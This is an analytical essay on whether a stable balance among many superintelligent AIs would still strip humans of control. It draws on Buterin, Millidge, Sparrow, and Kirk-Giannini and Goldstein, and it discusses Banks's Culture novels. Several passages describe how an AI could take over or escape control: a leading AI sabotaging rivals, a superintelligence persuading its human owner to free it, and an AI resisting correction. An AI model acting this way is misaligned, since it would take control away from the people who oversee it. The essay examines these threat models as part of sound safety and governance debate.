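# Could a stable world of many superintelligent AIs still leave humans as pets?

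## What the question means

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A single system could run a chemistry laboratory, argue a court case and plan a military campaign, each better than the best human specialist. In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Robert Sparrow (2023) takes a nearly identical definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He also takes Bostrom's main reason for expecting superintelligence to appear, which is that an AI slightly better than its makers at building AI could build a better one, which could then build one better still. This process, called recursive self-improvement, might happen too fast for humans to interrupt because it consists largely of rewriting software.

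Most of the worry about superintelligence has focused on alignment, which means making an AI's goals and conduct fit what humans intend or value. If a hospital asked an AI to shorten its waiting list, an aligned AI would find ways to treat patients sooner, while a misaligned one might remove names from the list.

Another worry is how many superintelligences there will be. A singleton is a single agent that controls everything of importance, such as an AI that runs every army, bank and power grid and can stop anyone from building a rival. A multipolar world has several or many superintelligences, none of which can overpower all the rest. There might be a dozen, some working for states and some for firms, each with its own data centres and defences. Such a world has a stable balance if its distribution of power persists because the AIs check one another. If one of the dozen tries to seize its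 neighbours' data centres, enough of the others combine to stop it, and the AIs' expectation that this would happen again discourages later attempts.

### The hope, and the gap in it

Many people find the multipolar world the more comforting of the two. States have kept one another from conquering the world, and competition has limited what firms can charge, so perhaps rival AIs would keep one another from ruling over us. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein state this hope more precisely in a draft paper on how likely a singleton is, a question they call the polarity problem.

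Suppose that each new AI has a ten percent chance of being aligned. If one AI defeats all the others, there is a ten percent chance that the winner is on humanity's side. If a large population of AIs survives, about ten percent of them will be on humanity's side, so people will almost certainly have some powerful advocates. Even if most of the AIs are indifferent, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add, people might join coalitions and have influence in them, as small states do. People could also die as bystanders in a long war between AIs, a danger they see as peculiar to the multipolar world. On balance, they tentatively judge the multipolar world safer than one in which a single AI wins.

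The arithmetic works only if each AI turns out aligned or misaligned independently of the others. If developers copy one another's methods and train on much the same data, their AIs could easily turn out nearly all aligned or nearly all misaligned. A large population would then protect humans little more than a single dominant AI would.

There is also the matter of whether a population of rivals would last long enough to balance. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this with three lengths of time: the time the first AI needs to prepare an attack (AT), the time the second needs to prepare a defence (DT), and the lag by which the second trails the first (LT). The first AI wins outright if

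AT < LT + DT.

If the attack takes about 30 days to prepare, the defence takes 3, and the second AI lags by 15, the second AI is ready on day 18, before the attack comes. With modest uncertainty around those figures, the chance of a singleton is about 0.3 percent. If the attack instead takes 6 days, the defence 3 and the lag is 60, a singleton is practically certain. The inequality favours the attacker because a defender has to make up its lag as well as build its defence. The two philosophers make a provisional case that long lags and slow defences are both fairly likely, so a stable balance would be hard to achieve.

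Even if the defences hold and the balance among AIs lasts for centuries, people might still have no power. The model covers only which AIs can overpower which. Its three quantities all describe AIs, and the inequality would be the same if there were no humans. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein themselves start from the premise that superintelligences which act on their own to gain and keep power would shape the future "more or less exclusively".

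Competition protects customers only if they also have bargaining power, meaning something others need that they can offer or withhold. The comparison with firms makes this easy to miss because customers have money that rival shops want. A person with no money gets nothing from a price war. The aligned advocates in the thought experiment would be a real benefit to people, but that benefit would depend on what those AIs happened to want. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, concluded in 2023 that even a stable balance of this kind could leave humans as pets.

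### What would make people pets

In the pet outcome, humans survive, perhaps in great comfort, but only because AIs choose to keep them, and humans have no power to change the terms. This differs from enslavement, in which a master forces others to work because the master wants what they produce. Slaves can withhold their labour, and slave revolts and slowdowns have sometimes seriously harmed their masters. If AIs could do all work better and more cheaply than people, humans would gain no leverage by refusing to work.

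It is harder to distinguish the pet outcome from human rule with AI help, because the two could look much alike from inside. In both, AIs run the hospitals, the farms and most of the administration, and people live well. The difference is that under human rule, a parliament that dislikes its AI's advice can overrule the AI, replace it or switch it off without its consent. Parliament is not ruling if the AI goes along with it only because the AI is good-natured.

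Disempowerment is the wider term, covering any loss of humanity's ability to influence its own future, whether or not people come to harm. It doesn't require a seizure of power. In 2025, Kulveit and others set out the thesis of gradual disempowerment, in which humanity loses influence as AI replaces people in one institution after another.

Sparrow argues that kindness does nothing to make the pet's position acceptable, and borrows the argument from the political philosopher Philip Pettit. In Pettit's account, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces the interfering party to consider the interests or opinions of those it affects. A democratic state constantly interferes with its citizens, through taxes and speed limits, but doesn't dominate them, because they can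 contest what it does and, in the last resort, remove the government. A dog has no such recourse, so its owner dominates it even if he gives it the run of the house and never uses his power to shut it in the yard. Sparrow calls the pet's condition slavery, using the word more broadly than usual.

Sparrow argues that people would be unfree even under a well-aligned AI that interfered only for their good, because a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. For people to be free, he says, it would have to be impossible for the AI to turn on them. He concedes that an AI whose makers could guarantee it would never want to do so strains republican ideas of liberty to their limits, but he still counts people under it as unfree, since it could harm them if it wanted to. How much this should trouble someone depends on what they take freedom to be. Someone who thinks people are free as long as nobody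 actually stops them from doing as they please could agree with Sparrow on every fact of the case and still find nothing missing for contented humans under kind machines.

His paper does not discuss rivalry among the AIs, which might make a difference. In a stable balance, one AI may be unable to hurt people because a second would stop it. By Pettit's standard, this helps a good deal if people can make the second AI act. If it protects them only because it is inclined to, they are subject to its discretion instead of the first AI's.

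### Where the image comes from

The comparison predates computers. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler published a letter called "Darwin among the Machines", reprinted in *A First Year in Canterbury Settlement With Other Early Essays*. Butler predicted that man would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". He thought man would probably be better off as a result, because people treat their animals kindly.

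The modern version of the question goes back to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a report on a robot for *Life*, Darrach (1970) asked what would happen if a computer in charge of a nation's economy or nuclear defences came to rate its own efficiency above its ethical obligations. Minsky replied that people might never get control back and would survive only if the computers allowed it. "If we're lucky," he said, "they might decide to keep us as pets." Sparrow opens his paper with this remark, citing Darrach.

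A few lines earlier in the article, Darrach raises the idea of pulling the plug. Minsky objects that switching off a system that runs a country's economy is like cutting off its food supply, and that the Russians, only about three years behind in AI, would then have the Americans at their mercy. So rivalry already appears in 1970 as an obstacle to human control, because each side keeps its machine running for fear of the other's.

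The wording of the quotation may not be reliable. Minsky maintained that *Life* had misquoted him, a complaint that historians of AI link to the article's most notorious passage, a forecast of human-level machine intelligence in three to eight years. The complaint does not single out the line about pets, but that line comes from the same interviews, and Darrach was a careless reporter who called Alan Turing "Ronald" and misspelled the name of the robot Shakey. Later retellings are less accurate still. American Heritage (2001) has Minsky predicting in the 1960s that within ten years computers "won't even keep us as pets", which rules out an outcome that the *Life* quotation treats as possible with luck. Even an accurate quotation might be weak evidence of what Minsky believed. In *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me "Racist"*, Horgan (2026) recalls that before he visited Minsky in 1993,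 a former associate warned him that Minsky liked to make outrageous statements, and advised him to use only those Minsky had repeated three times.

Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, the mathematics of sending messages reliably, is the other person usually cited. In the popular quotation, he looks forward to a time when we will be to robots what dogs are to humans, then says he is rooting for the machines. *A sentiment from the late Claude Shannon, via Omni Magazine* (Fehlinger, 2001) repeated it in that form within days of his death. The best source is the interview itself, *Profile of Claude Shannon* (Liversidge, 1987), where the two halves are separate answers in the opposite order. Shannon says "I am rooting for machines" when Liversidge asks whether the growing strength of chess computers depresses him. Some questions later, Liversidge asks whether he could imagine being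 friends with a robot. Shannon says he could, very easily, and adds that he can picture a future in which "we will be to robots as dogs are to humans". *Omni* magazine printed a slightly different version of the interview, so its editors may have combined the two answers.

Read together, the two halves make Shannon sound as if he welcomed his own replacement, but the second half on its own is a remark about companionship between unequals. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by tech pioneer Claude Shannon* presents it as a warning in the headline and as a picture of mutual love and respect in the text. Shannon did tell Liversidge that machines might do almost everything better than people within a century or so, but according to Scientific American's *Profile of Claude Shannon, Inventor of Information Theory*, he doubted that they would take over. Neither he nor Minsky was offering an argument,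 and neither said what being a pet would involve.

### Five questions to ask of every case

"Pet" is vague, so people can argue at length about whether humans would be pets without disagreeing about anything specific. Five narrower questions make a case easier to judge. The example of an ordinary house dog shows how they work.

1. Are people's needs met? This covers food, shelter, medicine and safety, and also company and something worth doing. For a dog in a decent home the answer is mostly yes, though it may spend long days alone.

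2. Who could withdraw that provision? The dog's owner could, this afternoon, by driving to the animal shelter. Laws against cruelty restrain the owner, but other humans wrote those laws and other humans enforce them. The dog cannot file a complaint.

3. Can people refuse or leave? A dog can balk at the bath, and now and then it wins. It cannot leave in any useful sense, since a dog that slips out of the gate has no living to go to and somebody usually brings it back. For people, a right to leave is worth having only if there is somewhere to go where they can support themselves without an AI's permission.

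4. Who decides on births and upbringing? The owner decides whether to have the dog neutered. If it breeds, a human picks the mate, sells the puppies and trains them to suit a human household. Of the five, this is the power that reaches furthest, because whoever holds it can shape later generations to be content with the arrangement.

5. Do people have any say over the wider future? The family may move to another city, have a baby or vote for a new government, and all of these affect the dog. A fond owner will think about the dog when choosing a flat. It has no part in the decision and does not know that there is one.

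The dog does well on the first question and badly on the other four, which is the pet outcome in its plainest form. Human cases will be more mixed. People might keep control of their own families but lose all say over the wider future, or they might own enough property that no single AI could cut off their support.

If ten dog owners live on one street and none is strong enough to dominate the others, the peace between them is good for the dogs, because no one poisons a neighbour's dog in a quarrel. A neighbour who wanted a dog might even take in one that another owner had turned out. That would soften the answer to the second question, but it depends on some neighbour wanting a dog.

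## Buterin's argument that a balance among AIs is not enough

In November 2023, a month after the investor Marc Andreessen published a manifesto in praise of technology and markets, Buterin replied with an essay called *My techno-optimism*. He agreed with much of the manifesto. His chart of life expectancy over the past century shows a steep rise in which even the world wars are only dips, and he thinks delaying technology by a decade usually does far more harm than people realise. AI is his main exception because, unlike tools such as the printing press and the aeroplane, it may turn out to be a new kind of mind that overtakes ours.

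Buterin's remark about pets is a single sentence late in the essay, where he discusses what he calls polytheistic AI, the proposal that many people and companies should develop many AIs so that none grows far stronger than the rest. He doubts that such a balance would last, and adds that even if it did, "we get a universe where humans are pets". His reasons are in an earlier passage on science fiction, where he considers Star Trek, whose human crews give orders to their ships' computers. He thinks that arrangement could only be a brief transition, lasting perhaps a decade before the ships run themselves and no longer have wide corridors and artificial gravity.

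1. AIs will come to think far better and faster than any unaided human.
2. Wherever groups compete, those that leave decisions to AIs will outperform those that insist on human control.
3. Even without competition, a superintelligence could probably talk its human master into setting it free.
4. Decisions will therefore pass to AIs, whether there is one AI or many.
5. People who have no part in deciding the future are pets, however well they live.

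A balance of power among AIs does nothing to stop humans from becoming pets, and it may make that more likely. Each AI and the state or firm behind it must stay strong enough to hold off the others. A state that made its AIs wait for human approval would risk falling behind. So the rivalry that protects people from a single ruler also gives every side a reason to stop consulting people.

### The case for many AIs

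Buterin takes the polytheistic proposal seriously because he dislikes the alternatives. One is an international consortium with sole authority to build the most advanced AI, which he thinks would naturally turn into a minimal world government. Another is a superintelligence that takes one drastic action to make the world safer, such as destroying the world's stocks of AI chips, and then shuts itself down.

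Buterin doubts that people would trust anybody with that much power. In nine social media polls, he asked whether respondents would rather see one group monopolise highly advanced AI with a ten-year head start, or see it delayed by ten years for everyone. The group was a company, a government or a multinational body, depending on the poll. Delay won all nine polls, seven of them by at least two to one. The results are weak evidence about the wider public because the samples were small and people who answer a cryptocurrency founder's polls probably distrust central authority more than most.

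A worry about tyranny lies behind the polls. Emperors in distant capitals could not watch everyone, and they depended on officials and soldiers who sometimes refused orders. AI could watch everyone and robots could serve as soldiers, so Buterin fears that a board of five people might keep tight control of an entire country. In a 2024 interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, he said that any political theory drawn from human history would favour many AIs over one.

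Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, also sees a practical advantage in having many AIs, each soon replaced by better ones, because people can learn from their failures. If one AI is going to rule forever, its makers have to align it correctly on the first attempt. Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, points out that almost nobody predicted what today's AIs would be like. He thinks the alignment researchers of 2015 would almost certainly have failed to align GPT-4 without having seen it or its predecessors, yet a few years of trial and error produced methods that worked reasonably well.

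Moving towards a single AI is dangerous too. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* notes that several countries already have weapons that could destroy civilisation, and that they might strike first if they believed a rival's project was about to take over the world. They might do so even if the project's leaders meant well.

These arguments are all about avoiding disasters, such as a tyrant, a misaligned ruler or a pre-emptive war. They are good reasons to prefer many AIs to one, but they don't show that people would have anything to bargain with once the AIs are in place.

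### Whether the balance would last

Buterin has spent years trying to keep power spread out in Ethereum, a computer network with no central operator, and the experience has left him doubtful that this happens on its own. Everyone who helps to run Ethereum uses one of several competing programs, called clients. If most of them used the same client, a single bug could disrupt the whole network. The share using one client, Prysm, fell from above 70 percent to below 45 percent, which Buterin attributes to deliberate, coordinated effort by the community. He does not think the market would have done this unaided, since many markets drift towards monopoly.

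The Prysm story is encouraging in that a dominant program lost ground. But the people who brought this about could choose which program to run, and Prysm could not stop them, whereas a leading superintelligence might be able to. Buterin concludes that once AIs are more powerful than humans, no force would be left to restore the balance.

He is also worried about how AIs would grow. In the interview he distinguished exponential growth, which preserves the ratios of power among the AIs, from faster kinds of growth, under which a small lead gets bigger. He gave no figures, but a simple example shows the difference. Let AI A start with a capability of 1.1 and AI B with 1.0. If each grows in proportion to its current capability, so that

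dx/dt = x,

then A's capability at time t is 1.1eᵗ and B's is eᵗ. Both become enormous, and A is always exactly 1.1 times as capable as B. Now suppose that growth is proportional to the square of capability, because a more capable AI not only has more to build on but also finds improvements at a faster rate:

dx/dt = x², which gives x(t) = x₀ / (1 − x₀t),

where x₀ is the starting capability. The two AIs then develop like this:

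| Time | A | B | A ÷ B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 9.2 | 5.0 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 110 | 10 | 11 |

The race would have looked close for most of the period. At about t = 0.91, the formula makes A infinitely capable, which is impossible, so it can only apply before A reaches some physical limit.

B always reaches each level about 0.09 time units after A. At the start, A improves by only a tenth in that time, but by the end it can improve elevenfold. In Buterin's worst case, which is even more abrupt, one AI makes a single discovery, such as a way to multiply its computing power by a hundred, and uses it to find all the other improvements before anyone else does.

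Millidge thinks a single winner is less likely, and his main condition concerns the same two quantities. For the leader to escape its rivals, he argues, the time in which it doubles its capability has to be much shorter than its lead. With steady doubling, the leader's advantage is

2^(lead ÷ doubling time).

An AI with a six-month lead over its nearest rival is about 1.4 times as capable if capability doubles every year, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month.

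Early theorists of AI takeover such as Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined doubling times of seconds to hours because they assumed an AI would think at about the speed of a computer chip. Millidge replies that today's AIs produce at most a few thousand word fragments a second, and that training a successor commonly takes three to six months. A developer six months ahead would therefore have time for only one or two rounds of improvement. New data centres and power supplies also take months or years to build.

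He also suspects that self-improvement brings diminishing returns. Developers have to double their training resources for each equal reduction in error. Algorithms seem to improve by a roughly constant percentage a year, even though the number of people and machines working on them is growing fast. If returns diminish, followers catch up. For example, if growth were proportional to the square root of capability, A's lead of 1.1 to 1 would have shrunk to less than 1.02 to 1 by t = 10.

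Millidge leans only weakly toward this view and gives evidence against it. Computing power grew exponentially for decades, but as far as he knows, neither the hardware industry's staff nor its investment did. An AI that could learn new skills as it worked, without retraining, might also improve much faster than AI companies do now.

A leader that pulled ahead would still have to disable its rivals before they caught up. Millidge thinks sabotaging their computers would be quickest. A biological attack on their staff might take weeks or months to prepare, while winning elections or buying up the market would probably take too long. If the leader failed, the others could combine against it. He compares this to multiplayer strategy games such as *Civilization*, where the strongest player can beat any one opponent but not several at once, and the survivors usually settle into two evenly matched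 blocs.

This is an answer to Buterin's claim that nothing could restore the balance, since the other AIs could. The games are an imperfect model, though, because their players talk to one another instantly and mostly care only about winning. Millidge notes that real states have often had other aims, and that AIs might prefer dividing the universe by agreement to fighting over it. In either case, the AIs would be protecting their own position. A coalition formed to contain the strongest AI would have no particular reason to give people a say.

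When Millidge wrote in January 2026, the leading AI companies seemed to be roughly even. He notes that this is weak evidence about whether there will be a single winner, because people who expect one also expect a close race beforehand.

Faster progress would favour a single winner only if rivals could not quickly copy the speed-up. If AI sped up its own development enough to halve the doubling time, and the leader stayed the same number of months ahead, its advantage would be squared, so a twofold advantage would become fourfold. But if rivals sped up equally, they would close the gap in half the time, and the leader's advantage would be no greater than before.

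Buterin has become more hopeful that people can influence the balance. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he criticised a scenario in which the leading AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. He objected that the scenario gives that AI almost godlike powers while leaving everyone else's defences roughly as they are today. He suggested that better air filtering and ventilation could reduce the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, immediate notice of infection threefold, and even crude improvements to immunity 1.5-fold. Together these would reduce transmission about eighteenfold. He argued that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second strongest can put sensors and filters in our buildings.

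Such defences would not have to be perfect, because a good chance of partial failure might deter an AI from attacking. They would depend on local authorities that the leading AI did not control, and on computer systems that it couldn't hack all at once. People would also have to keep believing that defence was worth the trouble. Buterin argues that people can still influence how dominant the leading AI becomes, and he opposes helping one well-meaning company to win the race.

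This is consistent with what Buterin wrote about pets, because the later essay is about how people could stay alive. People who get their air filters from the second-strongest AI are safer from the strongest, but they may have no control over either.

### Why decisions would pass to AIs

Buterin expects people to lose control even if the balance holds. His first reason is that human control is slow and badly informed. A person who gives orders to a superintelligence knows less than it does and reasons less well, so a civilisation that insists on human decisions will lose ground to one that doesn't. In the interview he said that if any competition remains, the side willing to hand over its decisions completely will win.

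Compound growth shows how fast this could happen. Suppose two societies are the same size. In one, people make the important decisions and the economy grows by 10 percent a year. In the other, AIs make those decisions and the economy grows by 30 percent a year. These rates are invented for illustration.

| Year | Human-run society | AI-run society | Human-run share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
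| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 5 | 1.6 | 3.7 | 30% |
| 10 | 2.6 | 13.8 | 16% |
| 20 | 6.7 | 190 | 3.4% |

The human-run society's economy is almost seven times as large as when it started, which is exceptional growth by ordinary standards, but it has become small next to its neighbour's. That matters only if the neighbour can turn its size into power, for example by outbidding the human-run society for energy and land or by building an army it could not resist. If defence takes few resources and the larger society leaves the smaller one alone, people could go on governing themselves with 3.4 percent of the world's output.

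The result also depends on how much human control slows growth. If it reduces growth by one percentage point instead of twenty, so that the rates are 10 and 11 percent, the human-run society still has about 45 percent of the total after twenty years and 29 percent after a century. That would leave people several generations to respond.

How much human control would slow an AI economy probably depends on the kind of decision. Requiring a person to approve every chip design would slow it drastically, while an annual parliamentary vote on its broad aims would hardly slow it at all. Societies could keep control over broad aims and give up approval of individual designs. But members of parliament would be relying on AI forecasts to choose among options drafted by AIs, and might understand very little of either.

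Competition between the two societies would reward delegation to AIs, but people in the faster society would not win, because they would have given up control too. They may be extremely rich, but if their AIs stopped providing for them, they would have no more recourse than a dog has.

The same pressure can act on firms within a single country, even without conquest. In *The Silent Consensus*, a lecture at Harvard in late 2026, an OpenAI employee describes a company whose AIs do research, negotiate contracts and allocate capital better than rivals whose staff work alongside AI. If human involvement only slows the company down, its managers and owners have a strong incentive to "take their hands off the wheel". The lecturer warns that markets across the economy might come to serve the demands of machines as much as those of people, or more. Firms are less sheltered from this pressure than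 countries, because their customers and investors can leave at any time.

But governments can control firms more easily than firms can control one another. If a law requires human approval for certain decisions, every firm in the country faces the same delay, and none loses business to a domestic rival by obeying. The law would last as long as foreign competition was weak or the government could keep it out.

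Between countries, the same protection would require an agreement that each side could verify. Buterin thinks a treaty on the most advanced hardware would probably be the least intrusive and most robust way to slow the riskiest AI development. He adds that governments must not let their armed forces claim an exemption. A hardware treaty would be much easier to verify than a treaty against delegating decisions to AI, because inspectors can count chips, but a minister's signature on an order doesn't show whether the minister made the decision.

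An agreement would also have to come early. After five years the human-run society in the example still has 30 percent of the total and could offer its neighbour a lot in return for restraint, but after twenty years it has little to offer. This is one advantage of acting before superintelligence exists. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario that Buterin criticised, has proposed acting that early. It wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

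Some people in the industry also think no company can solve the problem alone. In November 2026 Meta's chief AI officer, Alexander Wang, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, he thought a future with more human agency was possible but would probably require the whole industry to leave its default path.

### The eight-year-old master

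Buterin's second reason would apply even if there were no competition, or if a treaty had removed it. He asks readers to imagine being the legal slave of an eight-year-old, and asks whether they could persuade the child to sign a paper setting them free if they could talk to the child for long enough. He admits that he has not run the experiment, but his instinctive answer is a strong yes. A superintelligence would have at least as great an advantage over its human owners, so their legal authority over it would not last.

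The comparison assumes that the servant wants to be free. A human slave would, but an AI might not, and one aim of alignment is to build AIs that don't try to escape correction. An AI that didn't want to be free would have no reason to start the conversation. Competition would still push its owners to delegate, so Buterin's conclusion doesn't depend on the comparison, which is persuasive only to someone who already expects alignment to be incomplete.

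Real eight-year-olds also have more protection than this one. A court would not enforce a contract in which a child signed away their property, and parents or guardians can step in. But adults run those protections, and in a world of superintelligences, only other AIs would be capable enough to fill the adults' role.

In 2025, Buterin suggested that when a superintelligence tries to persuade someone, that person should have another AI to analyse what it says. This second AI would run on the person's own device, be loyal to them and be only slightly less capable than the superintelligence. If everyone had such an adviser, they could consult it before agreeing to anything. A balance among AIs would help here, because if one AI were far ahead, no adviser could see through its arguments.

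But people who can't follow the argument between two superintelligences have to take their AI adviser's word for it. They can't tell whether the adviser has understood the argument, or whether it is still on their side. Comparing several advisers from different makers might give them some assurance, but only if the advisers had not all learned the same mistakes and were not cooperating with one another.

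### Merging with the machines

Buterin's remedy is for people to become superintelligent themselves. He told Wiblin that if superintelligence is going to run the world, people who want to keep their agency should choose human superintelligence over AI superintelligence. He thinks somebody will eventually build a superintelligent AI unless a world government watches every small group with a few powerful chips. He also thinks no team of humans using tools with their hands could compete with such an AI.

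The path he proposes begins with ordinary software. An artist might go through twenty rounds with an AI image generator, erasing parts of a picture and asking it to redraw them. Later tools could track the user's eyes. Brain-computer interfaces, which read signals from the brain and may also send signals back, would come next and could shorten the exchange between person and machine from seconds to milliseconds. Biological enhancement might improve the brain directly. The last stage is uploading, or copying a person's mind onto a computer, where it could have backups and would no longer depend on a fragile body.

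Buterin acknowledges that parts of this are alarming. Some of the changes are irreversible, the rich might get them first, and a company that made brain implants could read and write to its customers' minds. So he wants a security-minded open-source movement to lead the work instead of closed companies.

In 2026 Buterin has mostly talked about the early steps on this path. In February a developer known as Sigil described an AI agent that could earn its own money, improve itself and make copies of itself. Buterin objected to "lengthening the feedback distance" between humans and AIs, according to ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates*. A month later, *AI With Us, Not Without Us* (Buterin, 2026) called for AI that works as a bicycle for the mind rather than a car whose passenger falls asleep. Users would decide which actions an AI agent may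 take alone and which need human confirmation, and could correct it while it works. In May he returned to the risk of relying too much on automated systems in *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026), a conversation published through Andreessen's investment firm.

Buterin concedes that collaborative AI is harder to scale up quickly than fully automated AI. His own argument about competition makes this concession awkward, because if collaborative AI is slower, the people who choose it will fall behind for the same reason as the human-run society.

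In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin objected to the whole idea of merging humans with AI. He doubted that brain-computer interfaces would be ready in time, since dangerous AI might arrive within five or ten years. He also asked Buterin to imagine designing something to fly from New York to London as fast as possible. Nobody would build the machine around a live bird, because the bird would contribute nothing and slow it down. He argued that a human brain inside a superintelligent system would likewise be an old component not designed for the purpose. The same pressures that make people adopt AI would then lead them to discard the human part. To prevent this, governments would have to ban pure AI and allow only hybrids, which Wiblin thought would be very difficult.

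Buterin replied that intelligence is not like flight. Engineers can define flight as a mathematical problem and solve it with almost no knowledge of society. But success in the human world often depends on politics, deceiving people and seeing through their deceptions, and human brains have been evolving to do these things for a very long time. He added that, in one sense, AI developers are already building the aeroplane around the bird. They train their systems on huge amounts of text and video made by humans, so human minds evidently contain something useful.

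The point about training shows that human minds have been valuable to AI, but it doesn't show that they will remain valuable. A developer who has trained a system on people's writing does not need to keep those people as part of it. Buterin's point about politics is also hard to reconcile with his analogy of the eight-year-old child. If a superintelligence could easily talk its way free of a human master, it must already be better than humans at reading and manipulating people, so social skill can't be what makes the human half of a hybrid worth keeping. Both claims could be true at different times if people kept an edge in politics for some years and then lost it. Merging would then give people a longer transition, but they would need some other protection when it ended.

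Uploading might avoid part of the problem, because engineers could speed up and redesign a mind that ran on a computer, though they would be replacing the original mind piece by piece. Competition would favour whichever changes made the upload more productive, and those might not be the changes its owner would have chosen.

A ban on pure AI would change all this, but a world that could enforce one could probably also enforce limits on delegation, and people would then have less need to merge. Buterin did not claim to have an answer. He granted that competition might eventually select against consciousness, a fear he raised in connection with *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson's book about an economy of uploaded humans. He said that if he lived in such a world, his first instinct might be to board a spacecraft and leave at 99 percent of the speed of light.

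## Banks's Culture: a comfortable life under kind machines

The Culture is the society in a series of novels by the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks, which began with *Consider Phlebas* in 1987. About thirty trillion people live in it across the galaxy, and superintelligent AIs called Minds run nearly everything they depend on. Nobody is poor or has to work, and the Minds are mostly kind. This is among the best outcomes anyone has imagined for humans kept by AIs.

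People who build AI know the books well. In *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, the literary scholars Boucher and McAvan report that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has called the series the best picture of a future after human-level AI, and that Dario Amodei of Anthropic has written that the Culture's values are a winning strategy. The two scholars themselves worry that the novels make government by machines look normal.

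*A Few Notes on the Culture* (Banks, 1994) gives the fullest account of how the society works. It opens with a reminder that the Culture doesn't exist. A novelist can make machines as kind as he likes, so the books are no evidence of how real AIs would behave. But because the books remove cruelty and scarcity, a reader can use them to ask what else, if anything, is wrong with being kept as a pet.

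### Many Minds, none in charge

No Mind rules the others. Most people live on Orbitals, ring-shaped habitats about three million kilometres across, each with room for up to fifty billion people. An AI called the Hub, often a Mind, sits at the centre of the ring and runs its factories, transport and communications. Starships have Minds too. According to Banks, the largest ships carry millions of passengers and can each do anything the whole Culture can do, so a Mind that disagreed with the others could leave with a civilisation on board.

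Banks thought space would favour this kind of independence. On a planet, an army can surround a rebel town and wait, but a ship that makes its own air and food can leave. Anyone who blows it up loses whatever they hoped to get from it. A stable balance here has a different basis than in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, where it depends entirely on whether a defence is ready before the attack comes.

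For nearly all of the Culture's history, AIs have designed the new AIs, giving them a wish to live, a desire to understand things and some pleasure in their own thoughts. In Hachette's *Iain Banks email Q&A August 2008* (2008), Banks added that each generation of Minds could adjust the next, and would probably produce fewer loners in wartime. Some new Minds still wander off as soon as they are finished, and the Culture accepts losing them as a consequence of making real individuals. An AI with a dangerous personality can choose redesign, a smaller role or exile under restraint. Banks gives humans no evident part in this, although the character of the next Minds matters to them more than almost anything else.

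### What people get

A Culture citizen does much better than a house dog on the five questions, but the later answers are less reassuring.

The Culture provides lavishly for its people. They live for 350 to 400 years, mostly in the physical condition of someone in their mid-twenties. They inherit genetic changes that let them switch off pain, release drugs into their own blood at will and change sex over about a year. There is no money, and work is a hobby. Even an isolated house has its own shaft down to a fast transport system on the underside of the Orbital, so people can live in the countryside and spend the evening in a city.

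Banks told Roberts (2014), who interviewed him for a doctorate on the Culture, that the desire to be useful was the only one the society could not satisfy from within itself. The Culture's answer is Contact, the branch that deals with other civilisations and tries to improve them. Banks compared Contact at its worst to the lady of the manor taking a basket of bread round the village.

The Hub could withdraw all this, and the Culture has no laws to forbid it. People who behave badly stop getting invitations to parties, and a small robot called a "slap-drone" follows a murderer for life to make sure they don't kill again. If a Hub behaved badly, other Minds would presumably intervene. Its human residents could do little themselves, and Banks doubted that the Culture could last long in its present form if the Minds all disappeared.

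People can refuse almost anything, since nothing in the Culture is compulsory. Someone who dislikes one Orbital can move to another, and at any time up to a tenth of the population may be travelling between the stars. Leaving the Culture is harder. Those who renounce it lose its technology, and Contact supervises their arrival in whatever society they choose, so that they don't start with too great an advantage over the locals. A would-be emperor can take a starship with no AI aboard to some backward planet, but Contact is free to follow and interfere. That is reasonable for the planet's inhabitants, but it also means that people who leave the Culture are never quite out of Contact's reach.

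The most successful departure was by a group. Just before the Culture's war with a species called the Idirans, its ships and habitats voted separately on whether to fight. The minority that lost the vote declared itself neutral and broke away, and many of its people never came back. This Peace faction still has millions of ships and hundreds of Orbitals. Its members kept their comforts because they took their ships and habitats with them, but they still lived with Minds.

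The Culture's humans are least like pets in how they reproduce. Women ovulate when they choose and can pause a pregnancy or reabsorb it. By convention each person bears one child, but nobody enforces this. If a parent mistreats a child, people close to the family may supervise the child's upbringing, usually with a Mind's help and after a small vote. Banks described the Culture's humans as far better behaved and much less neurotic than people today, and nearly all of them carry engineered genes. But he told Roberts that he had never worked out the society's early history, so readers can't tell whether these people's ancestors chose this temperament or something else chose it for them.

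Humans can also vote on the Culture's wider future, since anyone may call a referendum on any issue at any time. Everyone affected by the outcome, human or machine, has one vote. Most citizens are human, so humans could outvote the Minds on everything. But a Hub or another machine usually carries out the result, while humans take turns as liaison officers. The scope is narrower on a starship. Passengers might ask for more parkland or a detour to watch a supernova, and Banks wrote that even the most arrogant ships "at least pretend to listen".

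Banks did not explain what would happen if a Hub lost a vote and ignored it. The Hub may be the only one able to carry out the result, whereas voters in an ordinary democracy can turn to courts and police and, if those fail, take to the streets in large numbers.

### What the Minds do without asking

The biggest decisions in the novels are about secret operations, which a public vote would spoil. Contact has a secret service called Special Circumstances for work that most citizens would find shameful.

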